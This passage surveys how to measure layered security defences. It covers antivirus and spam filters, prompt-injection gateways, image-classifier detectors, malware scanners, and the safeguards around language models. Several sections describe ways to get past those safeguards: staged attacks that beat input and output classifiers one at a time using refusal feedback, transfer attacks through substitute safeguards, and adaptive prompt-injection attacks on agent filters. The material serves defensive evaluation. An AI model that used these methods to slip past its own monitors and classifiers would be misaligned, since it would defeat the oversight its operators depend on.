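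Measuring added coverage requires a record of which attacks each product catches. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo gathered data for such a record by sending virtual machines to links in spam email and saving the email, web addresses, network traffic and malicious program from each infection. This let them test an email filter and an antivirus product against the same attack, even though the two examine different data. Over five and a half weeks they recorded 1,463 infections, which they grouped into 36 clusters of similar emails. A product got credit for a cluster only if it detected every attack in it.

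The best antivirus product caught 29 clusters and the best service for flagging dangerous web domains caught 22. Together they caught 33, so the domain service added 4. Snort, which inspects network traffic, detected 27 clusters by itself and would have caught two of the remaining three. The email filter SpamAssassin detected 31 and would have caught all three. An organisation that already had the first two products would have caught only one more cluster by adding SpamAssassin than by adding Snort, and the attacks had all arrived as bulk spam, which favoured a spam filter. A late test would also have greatly overstated the average product's value on the day of the attack, because it caught 11.3 clusters at the first scan and 27.3 after weeks of updates.

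In language-model systems, an excellent guard can be nearly redundant if the model behind it rarely gives harmful answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a guard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The model behind it would have given a harmful answer to only 3 of them, so the guard lowered the attack success rate by 3 percentage points. A second guard, which could read images, reduced the success rate of requests in images from 6% to zero with that model, but from 60% to 2% with a more compliant one. A company could not predict which reduction to expect by testing this guard alone.

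### Switching a component off

The obvious way to measure a component's contribution is to switch it off and repeat the test. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveys 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The developers of 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating components. But if earlier components determine what a later one receives, anyone who removes the later one must also decide what happens to its inputs.

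Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested this on their research group's own gateway, which screens what language-model agents send to and receive from outside tools. Its earlier components forward borderline inputs to a classifier. Of 25,000 test prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier. Switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions if the gateway treated those inputs as allowed, and 135 if it left them unresolved and so blocked most of them by default. It changed only 12 if the gateway used its built-in procedure for an unavailable classifier.

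They then replaced all the classifier's answers with a fixed one. Answering "malicious" every time changed 12 decisions, and answering "benign" every time changed 140. The classifier's answers could therefore affect at most 152 inputs, all of them attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have beaten a constant answer of "malicious". Almost 97% of the inputs that reached the classifier were malicious, and the gateway's rules seldom released an input that the classifier called benign.

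Replacing the classifier's output with a fixed answer closely matches the hypothetical cases in the reliability formulas. A classifier that always answers "benign" misses every attack, and using one raised the number of attacks that got through from 2,416 to 2,556, a risk achievement worth of 1.06. Always answering "malicious" lowered the number from 2,416 to 2,404, a risk reduction worth of 1.005. Switching the classifier off and allowing its inputs would give a risk achievement worth of 1.28, but most of that increase comes from bypassing the default block.

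Replacing the later classifier with a much more accurate one changed only 16 decisions. The same replacement in an earlier component, which helps decide where inputs go, changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and produced fewer false alarms. The original gateway was unusually strict about releasing inputs, so these figures don't apply to every defence. In a second system built from public classifiers, about half of the inputs reaching the later classifier were harmless, and the rules released more of them. The later classifier in that system made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two fixed answers.

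### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

All the reliability measures above count only harmful inputs. A fair comparison must also hold the whole system's false-alarm rate constant. The tester chooses an acceptable rate, adjusts the thresholds until each version meets that rate, and then compares the residual risks.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a defence lets through 2% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless inputs. Adding a gate cuts the residual risk by 40%, to 1.2%, but raises false alarms to 2%. If lowering the existing thresholds until false alarms reached 2% would have cut the residual risk to 1%, the new gate reduces risk less than the existing components could at the same false alarm rate.

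Even when every component has the same false-alarm rate, the total rate depends on how much their false alarms overlap. Components that alter the input or the model's behaviour can also combine to cause refusals that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard in a seven-part defence to block 1% of the same set of harmless instructions. They then tried 100 other harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The full defence refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

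Thresholds also need adjusting for a component's position. In the system built from public classifiers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş set the later classifier's threshold on general traffic and then varied the traffic reaching it. Once more than about 74–88% of those inputs were harmful, depending on the rules for releasing inputs, the classifier performed worse than always giving the same answer. Readjusting the threshold for that traffic removed the loss, but where nearly every input was harmful, the classifier could still do little better than a fixed answer. In a comparison that keeps the old threshold, a classifier may therefore look weak only because its threshold is poorly set.

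### When the attacker adapts

The main objection to all these calculations is that they treat failure rates as fixed. Strengthening a valve in a power plant doesn't make a pump fail more often, but an attacker who meets a hardened router will look for another weakness. The router's improvement potential is calculated as if the same attack would continue after the router was hardened.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) makes the attack depend on the defence. The attacker observes the security controls and then picks the attack with the highest expected value, so the defender has to work out the attacker's choice separately for each possible set of controls. Let R(d, a) be the residual risk of defence d against attack a, and let a*(d) be the attacker's best choice against d. The gain from changing defence d into d′ is then

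R(d, a*(d)) − R(d′, a*(d′))

The standard measures use the same attack, a*(d), in both terms. If the attacker only wants to get as many files through as possible and can still use that attack, the measured gain is an upper limit on the real gain.

The router example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the attacker can either fool the router, as before, or write files that the specialist misses 60% of the time, but not both. Attacking the specialist leaves the router's error rate at 2%, so the risk from that attack is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.606. The defender can harden the router so the attacker misroutes only 20% of files, harden the specialist so the attack on it succeeds only 10% of the time, or do both.

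| Hardened components | Risk if the attacker targets the router | Risk if the attacker targets the specialist | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.815 | 0.606 | 0.815 |
| Router | 0.22 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Specialist | 0.815 | 0.116 | 0.815 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

Hardening the router reduces risk by 0.209, about a third of the 0.595 that the fixed-attack calculation predicted, because the attacker switches to the specialist, which becomes the dominant component. Hardening the specialist first would not have reduced risk, but hardening it after the router reduces risk by a further 0.386. The router is still the right place to start, but hardening it alone gives only about a third of the benefit of hardening both.

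Assessments of single components miss such combinations. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the US nuclear regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components can be significant even if no single member is. The committee also considered the thresholds for calling a component important somewhat arbitrary, and preferred to calculate how each decision would change the total risk. Shapley values can help with groups if they are calculated for improvements instead of components. In this example, they attribute 0.40 of the total reduction in risk of 0.595 to hardening the router and 0.19 to hardening the specialist.

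No formula can supply the entries in such a table, but testers can measure them by attacking the system again after each change. The tester specifies the attacker's access, knowledge and budget, then attacks the original system. Next, the tester changes one component and adjusts the system until its overall false-alarm rate matches the original. The attackers then start again, knowing what has changed and free to target any part of the system. The difference between the two results measures how much the change helps against that attacker.

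Testers can then rank components by how much improving each one increases the effort an attacker needs, instead of by how many attacks the improvement blocks. A hardened router might barely change the eventual success rate but turn an hour's work into a month's. As in the cheapest-route model, the relevant figure is the effort needed for the easiest remaining attack on the whole system.

Stolfo (2014) lists the attacker's effort and cost as a measure of layered defences alongside detection rates, but Boggs and colleagues call the methods for measuring that cost "nebulous". Hours of work depend on the testers' skill, and the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack developed offline. An attack may also fail only because the testers chose the wrong method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard classifier let through 3% of attempts by one automated attack but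 19% by another with a thirtieth of the search budget. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans warn in *Measuring Security* that any assumption built into a security metric is a potential vulnerability, which would include assumptions about how attackers will search.

Running new attacks against every version of the defence takes a lot of work, so the simpler formulas are still useful. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough failure rates, calculating Birnbaum importance, and then collecting better data only for the components that matter most. A security team could use the same method to choose which components to harden first. It would have to recalculate after each change, because the attacker may next target a component that scores low today.

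## Laboratory attacks on combined defences

The calculations so far use assumed values for breach rates, correlations and search effort. Some researchers have instead built combined defences and attacked them as a whole. Defences that stopped nearly all ready-made attacks often did much worse against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

### Faking one trait out of several

Battista Biggio and colleagues did early work on attacks against multiple classifier systems, which merge several classifiers' outputs into one decision. In *Multiple Classifier Systems under Attack* (2010), they asked whether combining classifiers makes a spam filter harder to mislead. Studies of biometric systems found that an impostor could defeat a system that checks several traits, such as face and fingerprint, by faking just one, although checking more traits should make a system harder to fool.

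This can happen when a system adds up the scores for the traits instead of checking each one separately. Suppose a lock scores the face and the fingerprint from 0 to 1 and opens if the total reaches 1. An impostor's own face scores 0.2, but a good copy of the owner's fingerprint scores 0.9, so the total is 1.1 and the lock opens. The face check worked correctly, but the high fingerprint score outweighed the low face score. If the lock required at least 0.5 for each trait, the impostor would fail.

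The stricter lock, a gate chain, would also shut out the owner whenever either reading was poor. Adding the scores avoids this, but the lock's security then depends on the trait that is easiest to copy. The quality of the copy also matters, since a cruder fingerprint that scored 0.7 would not open either lock.

### Three combined defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They gave themselves white-box access and designed each attack for the defence it targeted. They took 100 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They dropped the images that the classifier already got wrong and looked for the smallest change to the rest that would defeat each defence.

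The first defence, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels. If the results differ too much, the system rejects the image. The two simplifications are meant to complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial images from harmless ones, in tests with attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

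He and colleagues defeated it on every image. The table gives the average size of the change they needed, measured as the distance between the original and altered images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Feature squeezing, which combines them | 4.76 | 0.601 |

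On the digits, the combination required a change 23% larger than its stronger component did. On the photographs, it required a smaller change than its stronger component, colour reduction. An image that gets the same wrong answer in all three versions also defeats colour reduction, so the attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed the smallest change that would have worked. These figures show only that a change of a certain size is enough, and a better attack may need less.

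The second defence used 21 classifiers to recognise ten digits. One handled all the digits, and each of the others specialised in some of them. The defence treated disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. He and colleagues made all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. This required a change to the image 81% larger than the one needed to fool a single classifier. Part of that increase may come from targeting a particular wrong digit, which is harder than causing any mistake.

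For the third defence, He and colleagues combined three detectors developed by separate research groups, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Defeating all three required a change of 0.18 on the photographs, compared with 0.11 for an undefended classifier. He and colleagues describe both changes as imperceptible.

They also tested how often an image made to fool one of these detectors would fool the others. Images made against the detector by Gong and colleagues fooled the one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, and images made against the detector by Metzen and colleagues did so 92% of the time. Adding the Feinman detector to either of the other two therefore gave almost no extra coverage against this attack. The rates between the Gong and Metzen detectors were much lower, at 43% and 51% in the two directions. An attack aimed at all three detectors at once still succeeded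 with a small change to the image, although those lower rates might have suggested that the Gong and Metzen detectors would work well together.

He et al. had the parameters of every detector, so they could combine the detectors into one function and calculate which changes to an input would lower the highest detector score. Having to beat several components at once hinders an attacker with this access much less than one who has to search at random.

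*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few, because each works against only some attacks, and that a large and varied collection could cover the gaps. Its classifiers each learn from images altered in a different way, and then vote. The defence with 21 classifiers suggests that having many classifiers is not enough by itself. But those classifiers differed in which digits they recognised rather than in how they processed the image, so the result doesn't rule out *ATHENA*'s design.

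### A staged attack on language-model safeguards

McKenzie and colleagues attacked a gate chain without access to its parameters. They placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. They compared six smaller models as classifiers at the 15% false-refusal rate mentioned earlier. Their main test was ClearHarm, a set of requests about weapons for which any useful answer would be plainly dangerous.

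They began with three published attacks that took no account of the classifiers. The best overall, PAP, succeeded on 99% of the ClearHarm requests against Qwen3-14B without classifiers. Most of the open safeguard models did badly. PAP succeeded on 64% of requests with WildGuard as the classifier and 84% with Llama Guard 4. A second attack, ReNeLLM, reversed that order, succeeding on 100% with WildGuard and 28% with Llama Guard 4, so even the ranking of single classifiers depended on the attack.

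The strongest classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that McKenzie and colleagues gave only written instructions and a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a specialised safeguard derived from the same model. With Gemma 2 as both input and output classifier, all three published attacks had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm.

McKenzie and colleagues then attacked this version, developing a part of the attack for each component in turn and combining the parts. They could see only what the chain returned, but they could tell whether the input classifier, the language model or the output classifier had stopped each attempt. The best of four such combinations succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rephrasings of each request.

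The work took 507 hours on an H100, a widely used AI processor, and cost about $1,000, not counting the considerable computing the researchers used to find good settings. The input classifier accounted for 71 of the hours and the output classifier for 436. The output classifier took longer partly because the researchers could reach it only through the language model, which had to write an answer for every attempt, and partly because they ran three times as many searches against it.

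If these hours fairly measure effort, doubling the work needed to defeat the output classifier would raise the total from 507 hours to 943, while doubling it for the input classifier would raise the total only to 578. The output classifier would therefore be the better one to harden against this attacker, though the extra work would cost the attacker less than $900.

The combined attack also succeeded less often than PAP did against the bare model, at 71% compared with 99%. The classifiers blocked few of the additional failures, since the same attack did only slightly better on the model without them. The parts that defeated the classifiers interfered with the request, so the model's answers were less helpful or drifted off the subject. Most of the classifiers' remaining protection therefore came indirectly, from what an attacker had to add to get past them. McKenzie and colleagues optimised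 each part of the attack separately, and they suggest that a later version could reduce the interference by accounting for it during the search.

### What the attacker learned from refusals

McKenzie and colleagues could carry out the separate searches described earlier because they knew which component had blocked each attempt. They also tried a transfer attack that did not need this information. They built a substitute chain from a different model with simpler instructions, developed an attack on it using its scores, and then used that attack on the original chain. The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests and took only 15 hours of computing, which cost about $30. It sent the original chain no more than 40 queries per request, so a company watching for suspicious activity would have had much less to notice.

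The test behind the 33% figure somewhat favoured the attacker. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising versions of the attack by testing them on individual components of the target, which an attacker in this position could not do. They argue that trying different versions on the whole chain would also work in principle. The transfer attack also relied on the output classifier judging only the complete answer, so it would have failed against a classifier that scores text as it is generated, like the one in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

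The attacks with success rates of 71% and 33% differed in their search methods, training data and computing budgets, as well as in whether the attacker could identify the source of a refusal. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how much hiding that source would reduce the success rate.

The first remedy McKenzie and colleagues propose is to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the language model write the refusal even when a classifier has blocked the request. Response times can also reveal which stage blocked a request, so they suggest sending blocked requests through the remaining stages anyway. In a gate chain this should add little computation, because accepted requests already pass through every stage and most ordinary requests are accepted. It would add more in a design that saves computation by sending only suspicious conversations to a second classifier, because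 hiding the difference could mean running that classifier on everything.

Transfer attacks are harder to prevent. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to release their safeguard models, or close relatives of them, as downloads or as separate moderation services. They also recommend training safeguards on private data or building them from an unreleased model, so that an attacker's substitute resembles the deployed safeguard less closely. They did not test how much any of these measures would help. They warn that complete secrecy is difficult, since attackers have recovered even encryption keys by measuring how long a computer took to respond.

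When the researchers tested two commercial systems from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, they could see or infer which component had refused a request. They again worked on one component at a time, though with different methods and more manual work. Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model rephrased the questions. Automated search alone failed because the input classifier blocked every attempt, leaving no feedback to guide the search. It helped only after the researchers had found a partial weakness by hand.

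The search also sent so many harmful queries that Anthropic would have banned the account if it had not approved the research. GPT-5 also gave harmful answers, but a slower check that reviewed finished conversations then restricted further conversations. Bans and later reviews can be an important part of a defence, but a test that allows unlimited attempts does not measure their effect. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses after McKenzie and colleagues reported them.

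The main experiment used small open models as classifiers, and stronger ones might have made the attack much harder. When McKenzie and colleagues changed the guarded model or used a broader set of harmful requests, the staged attack seemed to work better on some models than others, but its success rate stayed above 30%. GPT-4o alone judged the answers, and it counted one as a success only if it gave full marks for being both specific and convincing. This is a strict standard, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, so the success rate may overstate how often an attacker would get instructions that work.

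### Stronger attacks where weaker ones fail

In a prompt injection, hidden instructions reach the language model while it works for an innocent user. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two filters for AI agents that use tools such as email or databases. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool sends back, leaving out suspicious instructions.

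Bhagwatkar and colleagues first used standard attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without a filter, 58% of the attacks succeeded. The Minimizer reduced this to 18% and the Sanitizer to zero. Using both filters also reduced it to zero, but the agent completed only 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% with the Sanitizer alone. On these figures, adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer lowers task completion by 16 percentage points without improving security.

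The standard attacks were weak, however, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed a three-step test for the AgentDojo tasks that involve Slack, a workplace messaging service. They started with a standard attack. Where it failed, they tried seven templates that were more deceptive. Where those failed too, they had a language model write an attack using information about the defence and improve it using feedback for up to ten rounds. They ran the test on the Sanitizer and on PromptArmor, an earlier filter that detects and deletes injected instructions.

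| Step at which the attack first succeeded | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 8% | 0% |
| Deceptive templates | 64% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30% |

PromptArmor's developers had reported a success rate of 0.47% for attacks on AgentDojo. The templates defeated PromptArmor on most of the Slack tasks without being adjusted during the attack. The Sanitizer held up better, but a 30% attack success rate is far from the "perfect security" that Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim for their filters on existing benchmarks.

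The adaptive attacker appears to have done much worse against PromptArmor than against the Sanitizer, partly because it had fewer cases left to try. Only 28% of the PromptArmor cases reached the last step, and the attacker succeeded in about one in eight of them. With the Sanitizer, 87.5% of cases reached that step, and it succeeded in one in five. The cases left for PromptArmor had also resisted the templates, so they may have been unusually hard. If the adaptive attacker had gone first, it would probably have achieved many of the successes that the table attributes to the templates.

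This test used the Sanitizer without the Minimizer. The Minimizer looked redundant when the Sanitizer stopped every attack, but it might have blocked some of the attacks that got through later, particularly those meant to steal private information. A component that adds no protection against weak attacks can still add substantial protection against strong ones.

Benchmarks can exaggerate the success of attacks as well. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that another public test, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from about 74% to 9%.

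### Malware detectors in sequence

Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, built a malware scanner from four components that run in order from fast to slow. The first is a signature scanner with about 2,700 rules. The next two are learned classifiers, one that reads the file's raw bytes and one that uses features such as the functions the program calls. The fourth runs the program in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer, and classifies its behaviour. The scanner stops as soon as any component raises an alarm, so malware has to get past all four.

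The attack targeted only the feature-based classifier, which Ponte and colleagues considered the strongest component. They took 1,000 malicious programs that this classifier detected and added material from harmless programs, querying the classifier up to 100 times per file. In one version of the attack, 388 of the altered programs evaded the classifier. The complete scanner had detected all 388 in their original form and detected 86% of the altered versions, so about 54 of the original 1,000 files got past the whole scanner.

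Ponte and colleagues repeated the test with some components removed. The results depended on whether the scanner blocked files that crashed the emulator or let them pass as harmless.

| Version of the scanner | Altered files missed if crashes pass | Altered files missed if crashes are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14% | 7% |
| Without signatures | 29% | 11% |
| Without emulation | 24% | 24% |

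If the scanner lets these files pass, removing the signatures does more damage than removing the emulator. If the scanner blocks them, the emulator matters much more, although part of its contribution comes from crashing. Blocking also raised the false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 26% on the collection that supplied the test files, so the two columns compare systems that aren't equally usable. Ponte and colleagues recommend letting the files pass.

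The ranking also depended on the learned classifiers' thresholds. A second version of the attack, which added material only at the end of the file, at first gave a similar ranking, with signatures ahead of the emulator. After Ponte and colleagues adjusted the thresholds, the emulator contributed slightly more than the signatures, even when crashes counted as harmless.

The signatures' strong performance is surprising, because alone they detected only about a third of the ordinary malware in the same collection. Some caught altered files by accident, because the material copied from harmless programs matched rules that the original malware had not triggered. In one case, the supposedly harmless program may itself have been malicious. An attacker who knew the rules could choose different material, so this protection might not last. The attack also disabled some signatures, because they apply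 only to files below a certain size.

Ponte and colleagues used a transfer attack from one of the scanner's four components because attacking all four together was too complicated. Their 5% success rate is therefore more comparable to the 0% that ready-made attacks achieved against McKenzie and colleagues' classifiers than to the 71% achieved by attacks that took every component into account.

Other malware studies also found that an attack that fools one detector often fails to fool others. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that programs altered to evade one learned classifier were poor at evading other detectors, and that a majority vote would stop many of them. One likely reason is that the detectors examined different things. Adding code to the end of a file may mislead a classifier that reads the file's bytes, but has less effect on a detector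 that compares the whole file with known malware. The three image detectors that He and colleagues combined had more in common, since they all looked for signs of alteration in images given to the same classifier.

Results for commercial products are harder to interpret because vendors reveal little about the components. An attack described in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) succeeded more than 95% of the time against three learned classifiers, but 11% to 75% of the time against five commercial antivirus products. The wide range suggests that the products' other components, or better classifiers, make a considerable difference, but the test can't separate their effects.

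Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, submitted altered malware to VirusTotal and found that the number of engines flagging a file fell by 54.5% on average. If 50 engines had flagged the original, about 23 would still flag the altered version. A user who relied on one of the 27 or so engines that now missed it would be exposed, but a system that blocked any file flagged by at least four engines would still stop it.

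## Laboratory measurements of whether safeguards fail together

Most of the experiments above measured how often an attack got through a combined defence, but few measured how much the components' failures overlapped. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap for seven safeguards around a language model. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but the overlap was about as large between repeated runs of one attack on a model with no safeguards. One of the seven safeguards provided almost all the protection against their main attack.

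### Three different questions

Asking whether two safeguards fail together can mean any of three questions. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against both when a tester attacks each separately. The second is whether both let the same prompt through. The third is how often an attacker can beat the combined defence, which is what a company running the safeguards together mainly wants to know. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that nobody had properly measured the overlap before because people confused these questions.

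Testing two safeguards separately can give the wrong count of harmful requests that get past both, because a real attacker would look for prompts that beat both at once. Suppose a tester has safeguards A and B and ten harmful requests. Separate attacks on A and B find working prompts for the same six requests, which suggests that six can get past both. The tester then tries the prompts that beat one safeguard on the other, and none works, which suggests that no request can get past both. An attacker looking for prompts that beat A and B at once might find them for three requests, or even for seven if the separate attacks had missed one through bad luck.

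A tester who puts results from separate attacks into the two-gate formula is therefore using the wrong correlation.

### Seven safeguards and two attacks

The experiments used two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. Attacks succeed easily against Vicuna, while Llama-2 refuses much more readily. The figures below are for Vicuna unless the text names Llama-2.

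Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard three times with each of 100 harmful requests, making 300 attempts per safeguard. Their main attack was a genetic search, which combines and selects prompts over many generations. It had access to how likely the model was to start complying and whether the safeguard would block a prompt. In the other attack, a second language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The genetic search tried a median of 720 prompts per request, compared with 24 for the rewriting attack.

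The table shows how often each attack succeeded against each safeguard alone. The last column gives the share of the 100 harmless counterparts to these requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
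| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual word fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the activations at a later stage | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Makes the model readier to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
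| Guard classifier | A separate model that checks the request and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Some success rates are slightly higher with a safeguard than without one. Each search against a safeguard began with the final prompts from the search against the unprotected model, so it had more time to succeed. The higher rates therefore don't mean that the safeguard helped the attacker.

### Comparing an attack with itself

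The genetic search involves chance, so it succeeds on slightly different requests each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times on the unprotected model, and the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, this implies that the search succeeds on about two-thirds of the requests in both runs, on about a fifth in neither, and on the rest in only one.

These runs had no safeguards, so the correlation can't come from a weakness that two safeguards share. Two safeguards that did nothing would also have a correlation of about 0.62, so a correlation between two real safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it is higher than that.

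Seven safeguards form 21 pairs. In the 15 pairs without the guard, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.620, by at most 0.026. Without that baseline, the correlations would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The excess is too small to mean much, because the three comparisons behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the uncertainty interval for a single pair in a single run was typically 0.343 wide. After two runs, no pair had exceeded the baseline.

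The two probes had the largest excess. They read the same network and were trained on the same examples, so they were the pair most likely to share a weakness. The experiment found no clear sign of a shared weakness, but it can't rule out a small one. The rewriting attack gave a similar result. Its baseline was only 0.296, and one pair without the guard exceeded it by 0.030.

Errors in judging the answers could also affect these comparisons. An automated grader labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, and when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated judgments, 4.7% of the labels changed. One of them then judged 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult cases. With those labels, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair that lacked the guard scored above it.

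None of this shows that the safeguards are independent, since most of these correlations were around 0.6.

The six pairs that include the guard had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. These low values are weak evidence that the guard covers the others' weaknesses, because it failed so rarely that its correlations could not be much higher. With breach rates of 3% for the guard and 72% for the likelihood filter, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. Nearly every request that got past the guard therefore also got past the filter, so the filter added almost nothing.

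### Why the same requests keep succeeding

A model may readily answer one harmful request but refuse another no matter how an attacker phrases it. As in the theory of coincident failures, these differences in difficulty make the safeguards' failures correlated even if the safeguards share no flaw.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the size of this effect in two ways. They first measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded on the unprotected model. Accounting for difficulty reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which the safeguards had only difficulty in common. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, 83% of the measured value.

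Difficulty explained less of the correlation in other conditions, accounting by the first method for 48% under the rewriting attack and 34% on Llama-2. The rest could come from a shared flaw, or from the benchmark or the grader.

The researchers had expected a different explanation. All seven safeguards surround the same network, so a weakness in it might undermine them all. Their experiment could not test this because it did not change the network while keeping the safeguards the same.

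The reason safeguards fail together may affect what a defender should do next, although it doesn't change how much protection a second safeguard provides today. If two safeguards share a flaw, replacing one with a different kind may help. If the model answers certain requests too readily, adding another weak safeguard may do little, and training the model to refuse those requests may work better.

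### Testing safeguards on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also collected the 800 final prompts from one run of the genetic search against each safeguard and against the unprotected model. They then tested every safeguard on all 800.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, so the model gave its usual answers with either one in place. That is why their failures had a perfect correlation of 1.000. The token-anomaly statistic and the middle-layer probe also changed very little, blocking 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard blocked 786.

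A tester can detect this problem by running the unprotected model on the same prompts and comparing its results with each safeguard's. A correlation near 1 means the safeguard has hardly changed which attacks succeed.

This comparison is more informative than counting blocked prompts, which would favour the wrong safeguard on Llama-2. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.965, and nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, which means many of the prompts it blocked would otherwise have succeeded.

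### Which safeguard provided the protection

The guard reduced the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The perturbation aggregator reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

Some of those five work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in machine-generated nonsense, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but neither blocked any of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. Testing with only one kind of attack could therefore make either safeguard look much better or worse than it is.

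The guard's effectiveness also depended on the attack. The 19% breach rate mentioned earlier came from the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search surrounds a request with framing sentences that the guard recognises, whereas the rewriting attack changes the request itself so that it looks harmless.

The guard provided little measurable protection against this attack, since 81% of attempts failed with it and 78% failed with no safeguard. The paper still describes the guard as useful, based on the 81% figure. The refusal-priming prompt, which had done nothing against the genetic search, reduced this attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. It also had the highest false-refusal rate of the seven safeguards, at 39%.

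A real attacker could try both methods. If a request counts as breached when either attack succeeds, the success rate is 76% without safeguards, 69% with the aggregator, 76% with the refusal-priming prompt and 21% with the guard. The guard is still by far the best single safeguard, but the success rate against it is about seven times the rate for the genetic search alone. Other kinds of attack might raise it further.

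### Predicting the strength of the whole defence

A company that has tested each safeguard separately can estimate the residual risk by counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of running the genetic search against the assembled defence.

| Defence | Predicted residual risk | Measured residual risk | Strongest safeguard alone |
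|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The guard was the dominant component against this attack. Removing it raised the residual risk from 2.3% to 57.3%. Removing the other six components instead raised the risk to 3.0%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

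The prediction was too low in every row, and except for the full defence, the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but much of it may come from variation between runs. If two safeguards had no effect, an attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time, as it does on the unprotected model. But with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two separate attacks would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, so the prediction would be about 7 percentage points too low. For the four real pairs, the gap was 7 to 9 points.

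Counting only the requests that succeed in several separate searches makes a defence look stronger than it is, because each search sometimes fails by chance. For example, the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic had a gap of 7 points, even though they had little opportunity to interact. Neither alters the prompt or the answer, and they blocked almost none of the fluent prompts.

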